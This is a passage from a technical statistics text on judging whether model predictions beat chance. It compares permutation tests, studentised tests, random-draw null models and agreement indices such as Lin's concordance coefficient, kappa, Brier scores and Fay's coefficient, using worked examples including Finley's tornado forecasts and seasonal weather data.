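A p-value doesn't measure how good the agreement is, but the mean of the shuffled scores can provide a scale for it. The *concordance correlation coefficient*, which Lawrence Lin proposed in 1989, measures how closely two sets of measurements agree in value. Hutson and Yu (2021), in *A robust permutation test for the concordance correlation coefficient*, define it by dividing the expected squared difference by the sum of the two variances and the squared difference of the means, and subtracting the result from 1. That denominator is the mean MSE of the shuffles, so for a set of predictions:

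Lin's coefficient = 1 − MSE/(mean MSE of all shuffles) = 2·r·s_p·s_o/((P̄ − Ō)² + s_p² + s_o²)

Lin's coefficient is therefore a *chance-corrected index*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Its values for the four rows of the table of predictions are 0.90, 0.28, 0.04 and 0.18, so it separates the four sets that the p-value did not distinguish.

The equality is exact only if the variances are calculated by dividing by n. Penn State's *Concordance Correlation Coefficient for Measuring Agreement*, a course page, includes a program that divides by n − 1, which would give 0.32 instead of 0.28 for the predictions with 30 added. The difference is negligible with large samples. The page's example comes from a trial in which nurses drew blood every hour through the night to measure the hormone cortisol, which disrupted the participants' sleep. Measurements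 every two hours had a concordance of 0.95 with the hourly ones, and the researchers decided to use the two-hour schedule in future studies.

Using Lin's coefficient in the shuffle test doesn't make the test sensitive to bias. Hutson and Yu write the coefficient as r × C, where C measures how well the averages and spreads match, and note that C is the same in every shuffle. Multiplying the model's score and all the shuffled scores by the same positive number leaves their ranking unchanged, so on any given data set a shuffle test of zero agreement must give the same result for Lin's coefficient as for r. Hutson and Yu nevertheless describe the tests of the two coefficients as distinctly different.

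*Cohen's kappa* applies the same idea to categories such as "rain" and "dry":

kappa = 1 − (observed share of disagreements)/(share expected by chance)

In the invented year of rain forecasts, 61 of the 365 forecasts were wrong, while assigning the same forecasts to days at random would get about 156 wrong. Kappa is therefore 1 − 61/156, or 0.61. A shuffle keeps the number of rain forecasts at 120, so kappa, the share of correct forecasts and the number of correctly predicted rainy days all give the same p-value. The test does not penalise a forecaster for predicting rain too often.

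*A generalized concordance correlation coefficient for continuous and categorical data* replaces the squared difference in Lin's coefficient with other distance functions, some of them less sensitive to outliers. It also extends the coefficient to categories, where it resembles kappa and weighted kappa. Weighted kappa gives more weight to some disagreements, such as "dry" against "heavy rain". With each of these coefficients, the analyst chooses a distance measure and compares the model's average distance with the average over shuffles.

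### Comparing indices of agreement

Many such indices exist, and they can rank the same data differently. Vallejos's *Agreement Coefficients for Continuous Variables* reviews those developed since the 1980s. Duveiller and colleagues wanted an index for comparing two data sets when neither is the accepted truth, and it had to be unitless, bounded, symmetric, easy to compute and easy to relate to r. They modified Mielke's index for squared distances and called the result λ. It equals Lin's coefficient when the correlation is positive, although they don't cite Lin, and they set it to zero when the correlation is negative.

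They tried λ and two rival indices on two global maps of plant growth for June 2007, comparing the maps within one type of land and climate at a time. Four of their twelve comparisons show the main differences:

| Land and climate | Correlation | λ | Watterson's M | Ji and Gallo's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland, northern temperate | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| Needleleaf forest, northern temperate | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.24 | −0.49 |
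| Deciduous forest, northern temperate | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Evergreen broadleaf forest, southern tropics | −0.14 | 0.00 | −0.09 | −2.59 |

Ji and Gallo's coefficient is higher for the deciduous forest, where the maps have practically no correlation, than for the needleleaf forest, where they have some. Duveiller and colleagues also found that a little bias could raise the coefficient in simulated data. Their advice against using it seems sound.

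Watterson's M is an arcsine transformation of Mielke's index, so it always ranks shuffles in the same order as Lin's coefficient but gives lower values when agreement is positive. The gap between r and λ is the most useful part of the comparison because it shows how much bias and unequal spread reduce agreement. For the cropland, λ is 89% of r. Lin's original version is better for judging a model, because setting negative values of λ to zero hides the difference between predictions that are unrelated to the observations and predictions that are negatively correlated with them.

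### Uncorrelated but not independent

The shuffle test can also mislead, in a subtler way, when analysts use it to support a claim about correlation. Suppose a forecaster can tell which Aprils will be extreme but not whether they will be wet or dry. Predictions and observations both lie 1 cm from the average in ordinary years and 3 cm from it in extreme years, which make up half the total. Separate coin tosses decide whether the prediction and the observation are above or below average. The long-run correlation is zero, but the predictions contain information about the observations.

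Whether the sample covers ten years or a hundred, its correlation depends mainly on the extreme years, when a 3 cm prediction is paired with a 3 cm observation. Shuffling breaks up these pairs and matches many of the large predictions with small observations. The shuffled correlations therefore vary less than the real ones do from sample to sample, which makes the forecaster look more skilful than they are. A one-sided test at the 5% level would pass this forecaster about 10% of the time, and collecting more years of data wouldn't lower that rate.

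DiCiccio and Romano give the general formula. If the true correlation is zero and the cases are independent of each other, √n·r has a variance in large samples of

τ² = average of (P − μ_p)²(O − μ_o)² / (σ_p²·σ_o²)

where the μ's and σ's are the true means and standard deviations. Over shuffles, the variance is about 1 instead. The two match when predictions and observations are independent, but otherwise τ² can be anything from zero to infinity. In the example of the extreme Aprils it is 1.64. If large predictions tend to go with middling observations, τ² is below 1 and the test passes too few models.

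Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) explain in *Randomization Inference* that shuffling one of two lists destroys any dependence between them, so the reference distribution is the one that independent lists would produce. The test is therefore exact for the null hypothesis of independence. Rejecting that hypothesis does not by itself justify concluding that the correlation is positive. If τ² is large and the true correlation is slightly negative, the test can often give a small p-value in favour of a positive correlation.

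Switching to ranks doesn't fix this. Yu and Hutson (2020), in *A Robust Spearman Correlation Coefficient Permutation Test*, used simulated data to study Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves. In some of the data, half the pairs came from a group with a positive correlation and half from a group with an equally strong negative one. The overall correlation was zero, but the plain shuffle test rejected the null hypothesis too often, and more often as the correlations within the groups grew stronger.

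### The studentised shuffle test

The remedy is to *studentise* the correlation, which means dividing it by an estimate of its own standard error. DiCiccio and Romano use √n·r/τ̂, where τ̂ is the estimate of τ from the sample. This simplifies to a short procedure:

1. For each case, multiply the prediction's deviation from the average prediction by the observation's deviation from the average observation. Call the product dᵢ.
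2. Compute S = Σdᵢ/√(Σdᵢ²).
3. Run the usual shuffle test with S as the fit statistic, working out new products for every shuffle.

The analyst has to recompute the denominator for every shuffle, because dividing all the scores by the model's own τ̂ would leave the p-value unchanged. For Spearman's correlation, Yu and Hutson replace the values with their ranks before the first step. Their published formula has no adjustment for ties and no +1 correction, so the analyst should add both. *PermCor*, by Fang, Yu and Hutson, provides the tests in a free R package.

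The new test is still exact if predictions and observations are independent, and approximately correct in large samples if they are uncorrelated but not independent. Hutson and Yu checked it on simulated data with a true correlation of zero, using 10,000 data sets for each distribution and sample size, and 1,000 shuffles per data set. A sound one-sided test at the 5% level should reject the hypothesis of zero correlation in 5% of the data sets.

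| Simulated data | Plain, 10 pairs | Plain, 200 pairs | Studentised, 10 pairs | Studentised, 200 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bell curves | 4.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.9% |
| Points on a circle | 1.8% | 1.2% | 5.6% | 4.8% |
| Random direction, exponential distance from centre | 11.6% | 16.6% | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Two-dimensional t distribution | 7.2% | 12.9% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Sum and difference of two very heavy-tailed variables | 9.0% | 20.5% | 4.4% | 4.8% |

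More data made the plain test worse in the last three rows. The studentised test stayed close to 5% throughout.

DiCiccio and Romano's simulations, which were smaller and two-sided, are less reassuring. For the heavy-tailed data in the last row, the plain test rejected up to 30% of the time, but the studentised test still rejected 11% of the time with 50 pairs and 7% with 200. Their table also contains an apparent error. It lists a rejection rate of 0.2% for the plain test on the exponential data with 200 pairs, where Hutson and Yu's one-sided rate was 16.6%. Both papers describe the same distribution, for which τ² is 3, so a two-sided test should reject about 26% of the time in large samples.

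The two tests can disagree on real data. DiCiccio and Romano applied both to the numbers of sheep and cattle on 19 large Australian farms, which have a correlation of −0.46. The plain shuffle test gave p = 0.039 and the studentised test gave p = 0.167. One farm, with 150 sheep and 707 cattle, contributes about two-thirds of the covariance. A pairing this extreme is strong evidence in the plain test, but the studentised test also accounts for the uncertainty it adds to the correlation.

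Hutson and Yu compared one expert's heart-scan measurements for 15 patients with the consensus of a group of experts. Lin's coefficient was 0.42, with a p-value of 0.007 from the plain test and 0.11 from the studentised one. They concluded that the agreement was not significant. The plain result is still evidence of some link between the measurements, but the studentised result shows that 15 patients were too few to establish a positive correlation.

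The studentised test can also give the smaller p-value. DiCiccio and Romano drew a random sample of 30 people from a heart-disease study of 462, in which blood pressure and obesity had a correlation of 0.23. The plain test gave a p-value of 0.091 and the studentised test 0.009. This sample was unusual, because when they drew 1,000 such samples, both tests rejected the null hypothesis in 186, only the plain test in 93 and only the studentised test in 35. The plain test therefore detected the correlation in 28% of samples and the studentised test in 22%, though some of the plain test's advantage may come from a tendency to reject too easily.

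Studentising can make the test worse when there are very few cases. In the five-pair example it raises the p-value from 0.042 to 14/120, or 0.117. Even perfect predictions would have a p-value of 8/120, or 0.067, because some imperfect orderings have a higher S. For example, the predictions 20, 10, 30, 50, 40 have a correlation of only 0.8, but their estimated standard error is small because all their products except the middle one are equal. The plain test is better for a handful of cases, provided that the analyst claims only a link. The studentised test is worth using when there are at least a few dozen cases, the data have heavy tails or changing variability, and the claim is that the correlation is positive.

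### Testing for more than zero agreement

An ordinary shuffle can test only for zero correlation, because shuffling produces zero correlation on average. Hutson and Yu extended the studentised test to check whether Lin's coefficient exceeds some higher value, such as 0.3. They find the correlation r₀ that would give a coefficient of 0.3 with the bias and spreads in the data. Then they put both lists on a common scale and subtract r₀ times each value in the first list from its partner in the second. If the true correlation is r₀, the resulting differences are uncorrelated with the first list, so the test can shuffle them.

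Unlike the test for zero, this one responds to bias. The original five predictions have a correlation of 0.9, and they need one above 0.3 to reach a concordance of 0.3. Adding 30 to each prediction leaves the correlation at 0.9 but raises the threshold to 0.975, so the predictions no longer reach a concordance of 0.3.

The standard error is harder to estimate here, and Hutson and Yu estimate it by leaving out one case at a time. In simulations with a true coefficient of 0.3, the test rejected 4% to 8% of the time with ten pairs and 4% to 6% with 200. They applied the test to two methods of measuring how much blood the heart pumps, using the averages for 12 patients. Lin's coefficient was 0.64. The p-value was 0.015 for agreement above zero and 0.12 for agreement above 0.3.

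## Drawing random predictions: the choice of mean and variance

Instead of shuffling, the analyst draws n random numbers in step 3 of the procedure and leaves the other steps unchanged. Unlike a shuffle, this test can penalise predictions for being too high or too scattered. Whether the model passes can depend on the mean m and variance v chosen for the random numbers.

### The average score of random draws

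Take a random prediction with mean m and variance v, and compare it with a fixed observation Oᵢ. Its expected squared error is (m − Oᵢ)² + v. Averaging over all the cases gives

expected MSE = (m − Ō)² + v + s_o²

The first term is the error from centring the draws on the wrong value, and the second is the error from scattering them. The third is the variance of the observations, which no choice of m and v can reduce. The formula holds for draws from any distribution with mean m and variance v.

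The expected MSE is smallest when m = Ō and v = 0, where it equals s_o². Draws with no variance are all the same number, so the random predictions with the lowest expected MSE are a constant forecast of the observed mean. In the ten Aprils, a constant forecast of 6 cm has an MSE of 3.0. Draws with mean 6 and variance 3 have an average MSE of 6.0, and draws with mean 8 and variance 3 have an average of 10.0. The same forecasts, with an MSE of 2.2, therefore look better against each successive null model.

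### How much the draws vary

The p-value also depends on how far the null scores spread around their average. For normal draws, the error in case i is dᵢ + √v·Z, where dᵢ = m − Oᵢ and Z is a standard normal number. Its square is

dᵢ² + 2dᵢ√v·Z + v·Z²

Z has variance 1, Z² has variance 2, and the two are uncorrelated, so the squared error has variance 4v·dᵢ² + 2v². The MSE averages n independent squared errors, which gives

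variance of the null MSE = [2v² + 4v(s_o² + (m − Ō)²)]/n

For normal draws, n × MSE/v follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom and noncentrality Σ(m − Oᵢ)²/v. Most statistics packages can calculate its probabilities, so the analyst doesn't need to simulate the draws. The table uses this distribution to test the April forecaster against draws with a mean of 6 cm.

| Variance of the draws | Average null MSE | Standard deviation | p-value of the forecaster's 2.2 |
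|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.61 | 0.027 |
| 1.2 (as in the forecasts) | 4.2 | 1.31 | 0.045 |
| 3.0 (as in the observations) | 6.0 | 2.32 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 5.66 | 0.002 |

As the variance increases down the table, the average null score gets steadily worse, but the p-value rises to a peak just below 0.05, at a variance of about 1, and then falls. Tightly clustered draws score well on average, but their scores vary so little that they almost never reach 2.2. The scores of very scattered draws vary widely, but their average is too poor for many to reach 2.2. The shuffle test gave a p-value of about 0.07, partly because shuffled whole numbers often tie with the original score and draws from a continuous distribution never do.

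The zero in the first row isn't really a p-value, because a constant forecast has only one score, which the forecaster either beats or doesn't. This comparison doesn't test whether a lead of 2.2 against 3.0 over ten years could be luck.

A wrong mean distorts the result more than a wrong variance here. If the analyst keeps the variance at 3 but sets the mean to 8 cm, an error of 2 cm, the p-value falls from 0.022 to 0.0004, which would make the evidence look more than fifty times as strong.

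Random draws with the model's own mean and variance have the same average MSE as a shuffle, but they can give a different p-value. Each set of draws has its own average and spread, which by chance can match the observations better than the model's do. For the five-pair predictions with 30 added to each, the shuffle gives a p-value of 0.042, but normal draws with the same mean and variance give about 0.21, because many of the random sets beat the model simply by being less biased.

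### The Consilience score

Neill, Kamps and colleagues (2018), in *Consilience*, built a method of model testing on a drawn null. They simulate fish and shrimp, and they were dissatisfied with the squared correlation, R². One of their models predicted how fast bluegill, a freshwater sunfish, would gain weight. Its first version had an R² of 0.83 over ten pairs, but its predictions rose about 2.7 times as steeply as the observed rates. An improved version followed the observed rates closely but had a lower R² of 0.77. A shuffle test would also miss the error in slope and would slightly favour the first version.

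Their score, which they call C, divides the MSE by twice the variance of the observations:

C = 1 − MSE/(2S²)

S² is the sample variance, with n − 1 in the denominator. Perfect predictions score 1, and there is no lower limit. The score sensibly ranks the improved bluegill model (0.86) above the first one (−1.18).

C is the coefficient of efficiency on a different scale. With many cases it is close to (1 + E)/2, so an efficiency of 0, the score of the constant forecast, becomes a C of about 0.5. An efficiency of −1 becomes a C of about 0. Neill and colleagues put their zero point at the lower of these two levels because it is roughly what two kinds of random prediction score on average:

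- the observations themselves, paired at random, for which they give an expected C of 1/n
- normal draws with the mean and variance of the observations, for which they give 1/(2n)

They found the first value by working through all the orderings of two, three, four and five observations, and the second by simulating 1,000 sets of draws for each of 48 combinations of settings, with up to 500 pairs. Neill and colleagues describe their conclusions about C as "empirical conjectures" and ask others to put them on firmer ground. The expected values take two lines to prove, using s_o² = (n − 1)S²/n:

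1. For observations paired at random, both lists have variance s_o² and the same mean, so the expected MSE is 2s_o² = 2(n − 1)S²/n. The expected C is 1 − (n − 1)/n = 1/n.
2. For draws with mean Ō and variance S², the expected MSE is S² + s_o² = (2 − 1/n)S². The expected C is 1 − (1 − 1/(2n)) = 1/(2n).

The second proof holds for any distribution with the right mean and variance, not only a normal one. In the simulations, the average C was about 0.005 higher than 1/(2n). The simulated draws excluded the extreme tails of the normal distribution, which lowers their variance by a percent or two and probably explains the difference.

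### How a constant forecast passes

To decide whether a value of C is significant, Neill and colleagues compare it with normal draws that have the mean and standard deviation of the observations. They fitted a curve to their simulated critical values, which at the 5% level is

critical C = 1/(1 + (log n/log 15)^2.5)

(Their printed version takes the logarithm of n but not of 15, and it matches their graph only with the logarithm of both.) For 30 pairs, the curve gives a critical value of about 0.36. The exact distribution gives 0.35, so the curve is accurate enough.

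A forecaster who predicts the average of the observations every time has an MSE of s_o², so C = (n + 1)/(2n), a value that Neill and colleagues also report. With 30 pairs this is 0.52, far above 0.36, and the p-value is about 0.004. The forecast is therefore highly significant even though it never distinguishes one case from another. It passes at the 5% level with as few as 12 pairs, and adding pairs makes it more significant, because its C stays above 0.5 while the critical value falls towards zero.

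Random predictions can also pass this 5% test if they vary less than the observations. By the formulas for the null MSE, a set of 30 random predictions with the right average but only half the standard deviation of the observations would pass about two times in three. The 5% guarantee covers only predictions drawn from the null distribution, with its full variance. Rejecting that null shows that the predictions are not such draws, but this may be because they are skilful or just because they vary less.

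The problem affects real models, such as a shrimp simulation that Neill and colleagues tested against the growth rate and two measures of metabolism observed in 75 experiments. They combined the three values of C in a weighted average that gives more weight to outputs less correlated with the others. An early version of the model scored 0.318. Their curve for the 1% level, which treats three outputs from 75 experiments as 225 pairs, gives a critical value of about 0.19, so this version was highly significant. But always predicting the average of each output would have scored higher, at 0.507. The final version scored 0.797, which beats both standards.

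Neill and colleagues recognise that their null model is not trivial to match. They argue that a model with a C near zero may still be useful, since getting a system's average and spread right without the data is an achievement. This is a reasonable defence of a model that predicts, say, the average growth of shrimp in a tank before the tank is filled. It doesn't apply if the modeller took the average from the same observations used for the test, and we can't tell from a significant C whether that happened.

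### Taking the mean and variance from earlier records

The constant forecast and the matched draws both use hindsight. A fairer null takes its mean and variance from records that end before the test period. If the earlier and later observations are independent and come from the same distribution, with variance σ², the expected MSEs are simple:

| Chance forecast | Expected MSE |
|---|---|
| Average of n₀ earlier observations, every time | σ²(1 + 1/n₀) |
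| Normal draws with that average and variance σ² | σ²(2 + 1/n₀) |
| One earlier observation, picked at random for each case | 2σ² |

The 1/n₀ term arises because the average has to be estimated. With 30 earlier years, it adds only 3% to the MSE of the constant forecast. Picking earlier observations at random is convenient because it doesn't assume a normal distribution and preserves any skew in the record.

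Neill and colleagues consider a null of this kind, in which each prediction is the earlier average plus a random deviation based on the earlier standard deviation. For ten pairs, they expect a C between about 0.05 and 0.55 if the system is stable. The formula for the expected MSE shows that this range is too high. Draws with the same variance as the observations have an expected C of 0.05 when their mean is exactly right, and less when it isn't. The expected C could exceed 0.05 only if the earlier record varied less than the later one.

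Taking the mean and variance from earlier records avoids hindsight, but a forecaster who always predicts the earlier average still passes the test, with an MSE about half that of the random draws. The analyst therefore has to compare the model with this constant forecast as well. If the data are strongly seasonal or change slowly, the analyst would instead use a seasonal average or a "no change" forecast.

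### Four sets of predictions against three opponents

In the five-pair example, with observations from 10 to 50, the matched draws have a mean of 30 and a variance of 200, so their average MSE is 400, compared with 200 for the constant forecast of 30.

| Predictions | MSE | Shuffle, p-value | Matched draws, p-value | Against the constant 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 | 40 | 0.042 | 0.004 | better |
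| 40, 50, 70, 60, 80 | 940 | 0.042 | 0.98 | much worse |
| 28, 29, 31, 30, 32 | 166 | 0.042 | 0.12 | slightly better |
| 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 200 | 1 | 0.18 | equal |

The matched draws detect the bias in the second row, which the shuffle does not. But they give similar p-values for the last two rows, even though the third forecaster ranks the cases almost correctly and the fourth doesn't distinguish them. The shuffle separates those two completely. With five pairs, the constant forecast isn't significant under matched draws, but it would be with a dozen or more.

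Mason explains why the choice of naive strategy matters for some fit statistics but not for others. A score is *equitable* if it rates all naive strategies equally, including random guesses and constant forecasts. Correlation is equitable if one counts the correlation of a constant forecast as zero. The MSE is not equitable, as the difference between 200 and 400 shows, so an analyst who uses it has to say which naive strategy the model has beaten.

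### Brier scores for forecasts without skill

The *Brier score* is the MSE of probability forecasts, where the observation is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the event happens in a share b of cases, the observations have mean b and variance b(1 − b), so random forecasts with mean m and variance v have an expected score of (m − b)² + v + b(1 − b). If m = 0.5, the terms in b add up to 0.25, and the expected score is 0.25 + v however common the event is.

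| Forecast without skill | Variance v | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | 1/12 | 0.33 |
| A coin toss between 0 and 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 |

None of the three forecasters has any information about the outcome, but the one that always forecasts with certainty scores twice as badly as the one that always forecasts 50%. A model with a Brier score of 0.30 would beat the last two forecasters but not the first, so whether it "beat random forecasts" depends on which forecaster it is compared with.

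Someone who knows the event's base rate, b, can do better by always forecasting b, which gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), or 0.09 for an event that happens 10% of the time. The score of 0.1 that Mason asks about is good for an event that happens half the time, where the constant forecast scores 0.25, but for a 10% event it is slightly worse than always forecasting 10%.

A shuffle test doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't test whether the probabilities themselves are right. Mason gives the example of two forecasters and two cases, with the event happening only in the second. Forecaster A says 10% and 90%, which gives a Brier score of 0.01. Forecaster B says 20% and 80%, which gives 0.04. Both put the cases in the right order, so both get a shuffle p-value of 1/2. Comparing them with random numbers between 0 and 1 instead gives p-values of 0.016 for A and 0.063 for B. But a p-value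 of 0.016 from only two cases is suspicious. It is small mostly because random numbers between 0 and 1 make very bad probability forecasts.

Switching to an equitable score doesn't work here either. Mason notes that no score for probability forecasts can be both equitable and *proper*. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. He thinks naive probability forecasts should score differently, because some are more reliable than others. The analyst still has to choose which naive forecast to compare the model with.

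### Yes-or-no forecasts of a rare event

When forecasts are yes or no, the MSE is the share of forecasts that are wrong. For example, suppose an event happens 10% of the time, and a forecaster says "yes" in 10% of cases and is right 85% of the time. The last column shows the 85% corrected for chance in the same way as kappa.

| Chance forecaster | Share right by chance | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
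| Tosses a fair coin | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Says "yes" at random in 10% of cases | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Always says "no" | 0.90 | −0.50 |

The same record can be impressive, weak or worse than useless depending on the null model, and the formula for the expected MSE explains this order. Always predicting "no" gives a mean of 0 instead of 0.1, which adds only 0.01 to the expected MSE. Predicting "yes" at random in 10% of cases gives the right mean, but the variance of the predictions adds 0.09.

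Medical researchers face the same choice when they measure how well two doctors agree. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, set out three common definitions of chance. In the first, both doctors toss a fair coin. In the second, which gives Cohen's kappa, each doctor tosses a coin weighted to their own rate of positive results. In the third, which gives Scott's pi, both toss a coin weighted to the average of the two rates.

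In their worked example, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heart rates during labour. One calls 6 abnormal, the other calls 9 abnormal, and they agree on 17. Depending on the definition used, chance agreement is 0.50, 0.52 or 0.53, and the corrected score is 0.70, 0.69 or 0.68 respectively. The choice of definition hardly matters here because both doctors call fairly close to half the recordings abnormal, but it matters much more for rare results. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* warns that the three indices "can lead to different conclusions" and recommends first testing whether the two raters use the categories equally often.

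John Finley's tornado forecasts from the 1880s show why the choice of mean matters. In Mason's rounded version of the data, Finley made about 2,800 forecasts and predicted 100 tornadoes. Fifty occurred, and he had predicted 30 of them. His forecasts were right 96.8% of the time. Placing 100 tornado warnings at random would be right 94.8% of the time on average, with about a 1 in 10³² chance of 30 or more hits. But never predicting a tornado would be right 98.2% of the time.

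Finley's forecasts beat the random null, which shows that he had some skill at predicting tornadoes. The constant forecast scores higher only because the share of correct forecasts counts a false alarm as being as bad as a missed tornado, a weighting that few people at risk from tornadoes would accept. When a skilful forecaster scores worse than a constant forecast, the problem may be the fit statistic.

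### Fay's coefficient and pooled draws

A drawn null can also mix the predictions and observations. This makes sense for comparing two measuring instruments, where neither set of measurements is the truth. M. P. Fay proposed a family of agreement indices that use this kind of null in *Random marginal agreement coefficients* (2005).

In Lin's coefficient, chance means one reading from each instrument, paired at random. Fay instead puts all the readings from both instruments into one pool and takes two at random. The pool has a mean halfway between P̄ and Ō, and two independent draws from any distribution have an expected squared difference of twice its variance. Working this out gives

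Fay's coefficient = 1 − MSE/(s_p² + s_o² + (P̄ − Ō)²/2)

This coefficient differs from Lin's only in dividing the squared bias by 2. *Measuring Agreement Using Guessing Models and Knowledge Coefficients* explains the same distinction for panels of judges. Pooled chance agreement includes a judge's agreement with himself, while the unpooled version compares only different judges. For yes-or-no data, pooling gives Scott's pi.

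Halving the squared bias has a large effect when the bias is large. The observations here are again 10 to 50.

| Predictions | MSE | Lin's coefficient | Fay's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 30, 50 | 40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40, 50, 70, 60, 80 | 940 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60, 60 | 1,100 | 0 | −0.69 |
| 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 800 | −1 | −1 |
| 80, 70, 60, 50, 40 | 1,700 | −0.31 | −1 |

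The last two rows show a fault in Lin's coefficient. Adding 30 to a perfectly backwards forecast more than doubles its MSE, yet Lin's coefficient improves from −1 to −0.31 because the extra bias also raises the disagreement expected by chance. Fay's coefficient stays at −1. Lin's coefficient is also 0 for every constant forecast, whether the constant is 30 or 3,000, while Fay's falls as the constant moves away from the data.

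Pooling reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. An MSE of 200 in this example could come from predictions that are all about 14 too high but otherwise perfect, or from unbiased predictions with the right spread and a correlation of 0.5. Lin's coefficient is 0.67 for the first and 0.50 for the second, and Fay's is 0.60 and 0.50. Both still give the biased predictions a higher score at the same MSE, which may or may not suit the purpose. *Normalization of mean squared differences to measure agreement for continuous data* derived the two coefficients from a common formula, compared them on simulated and real data, and found the properties of Fay's more promising. That seems right for readings from two instruments, but a forecast is judged against the observations, so there is little reason to let the model's bias enter the definition of chance.

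### Matching the null to the question

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* distinguishes tests of association from tests of agreement. For yes-or-no forecasts, the null hypothesis in a test of association is that forecasts and events are unrelated, while in a test of agreement it is that forecasts are right exactly as often as they are wrong. A constant forecast of "no tornado" easily passes the test of agreement, with about 2,750 right and 50 wrong, but shows no association. A fair-coin null is therefore suitable only when being right more than half the time would be an accomplishment, such as when the event happens on about half of all days.

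For numerical forecasts the choice is similar. The last column gives the answers for the ten Aprils.

| Question | Null model | Ten Aprils |
|---|---|---|
| Do the predictions rise and fall with the observations? | Shuffle | p is about 0.07 |
| Are the errors smaller than those of someone who guesses with the right average and spread? | Draws with mean 6 and variance 3 | p = 0.022 |
| Are the errors smaller than those of someone who always gives the average? | Constant forecast of 6 cm | MSE of 2.2 against 3.0 |
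| Do two instruments agree better than two readings picked from a common pool? | Pooled draws | Fay's coefficient is 0.48 |

Most people who ask whether a model beats chance want answers to the first and third questions. The shuffle tests whether the model can tell cases apart, and comparison with the constant shows whether its errors are small enough to make it useful. A forecaster has to do well on both, because a biased model can pass the shuffle despite large errors, while a constant forecast can't pass it even if its errors are small.

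The second question is worth asking when someone would use random numbers in place of the model. For example, an engineer testing a reservoir design may simulate random rainfall with a realistic mean and variance, because a constant 6 cm every April would never fill or empty the reservoir. If a forecasting model is to replace those random numbers, it should be compared with them. The analyst should then take their mean and variance from earlier records and publish both, so that readers can calculate the expected MSE.

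## Data with seasons, groups or autocorrelation

A free shuffle assumes that every prediction is equally likely to be paired with every observation. That is unreasonable when some predictions are for July and others for January, or when each value in both lists closely resembles the one before it. In either case, a forecaster with no useful skill can get a very small p-value. The analyst can usually fix the test by restricting the shuffle.

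### A forecast that only names the season

Suppose winters at a weather station average 0 °C and summers 20 °C, with a standard deviation of 3 °C within each season. A forecaster predicts 0 for every winter and 20 for every summer. The variance of all the observations is 3² + 10² = 109, and the difference between the seasons accounts for 100 of it. The correlation between the forecasts and the observations is therefore √(100/109), or 0.96.

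Suppose a forecaster predicts a temperature of 0 for each of ten winters and 20 for each of ten summers. These forecasts can be assigned to the twenty seasons in 184,756 ways. Only the actual assignment gives a correlation this high with the observed temperatures, so shuffling the forecasts freely gives p = 0.000005. The forecaster knows that summer is warmer than winter, but can't tell a cold winter from a mild one.

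A *stratified shuffle* removes the credit for knowing the season:

1. Divide the cases into groups, or strata, whose members have similar averages and spreads, such as all the winters.
2. Shuffle the predictions within each stratum only.
3. Compute the fit statistic over all the cases together, and count the scores as usual.

In the example, every shuffle within a season swaps identical predictions. All the shuffled scores tie with the forecaster's own, so p = 1.

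Suppose a better forecaster adjusts the seasonal averages up or down, and the adjustments have a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and a correlation of 0.5 with the actual departures from the seasonal average. The overall correlation rises only from 0.96 to 0.97, although a stratified shuffle of the twenty cases gives a p-value of about 0.02. The overall correlation is a poor measure of either forecaster's skill because the gap between the seasons dominates it.

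Bardsley and Purdie warn that a model of a strongly seasonal series "only has to forecast the seasonal means" to be highly significant. They recommend testing the residuals from the seasonal means instead of the recorded values, or using a fit statistic that allows for the season.

Subtracting each season's mean is enough if the seasons have similar spreads. Otherwise, freely shuffling the residuals can still mislead. If predictions and observations both have a standard deviation of 1 in summer and 3 in winter, the problem is the same as for the forecaster who could tell only which Aprils would be extreme. With equal numbers of summers and winters, a one-sided 5% test would again pass about 10% of forecasters with no skill. A stratified shuffle avoids this because it preserves each season's spread and average.

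Strata can be months, weather stations, patients or companies. Narrower strata remove more unwanted differences but leave fewer orderings. Three strata of two cases each allow only 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 orderings, so the p-value can't fall below 0.125. A long-term trend also makes averages differ between cases, but it has no natural boundaries to use as strata, so the analyst can subtract it from both lists before testing.

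### Two islands where forecasting is impossible

Pooling places with different climates creates the same false skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined an ocean planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather. Daily maximum temperature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 on both islands, but the mean is α on one and −α on the other. The forecasts for each island are random draws from that island's curve, independent of the day's weather.

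They simulated 40,000 days for each value of α and scored the forecasts on whether the temperature would be above zero. One score was the *Brier skill score*, which is 1 minus the Brier score of the forecasts divided by that of a constant forecast of the base rate. Another was the *equitable threat score*:

(hits − hits expected by chance)/(hits + misses + false alarms − hits expected by chance)

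Both should be zero for forecasts like these. The table gives the values to expect from their set-up when the analyst pools the two islands.

| α | Chance of a temperature above zero on each island | Brier skill score | Equitable threat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% and 50% | −0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 69% and 31% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 84% and 16% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 98% and 2% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

The forecasts do not improve down the table, but the difference between the islands grows. The pooled base rate is always 50%, so the forecasts are compared with a baseline that predicts 50% on both islands. That baseline becomes very easy to beat when one island is nearly always above zero and the other nearly always below.

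Pooling inflates the scores of skilful forecasts too. When α is large, good and mediocre forecasts both score close to 1, so it is hard to tell which of two models is better. In Hamill's own work, this problem made five-day wind forecasts look far more skilful on a common score than experience suggested.

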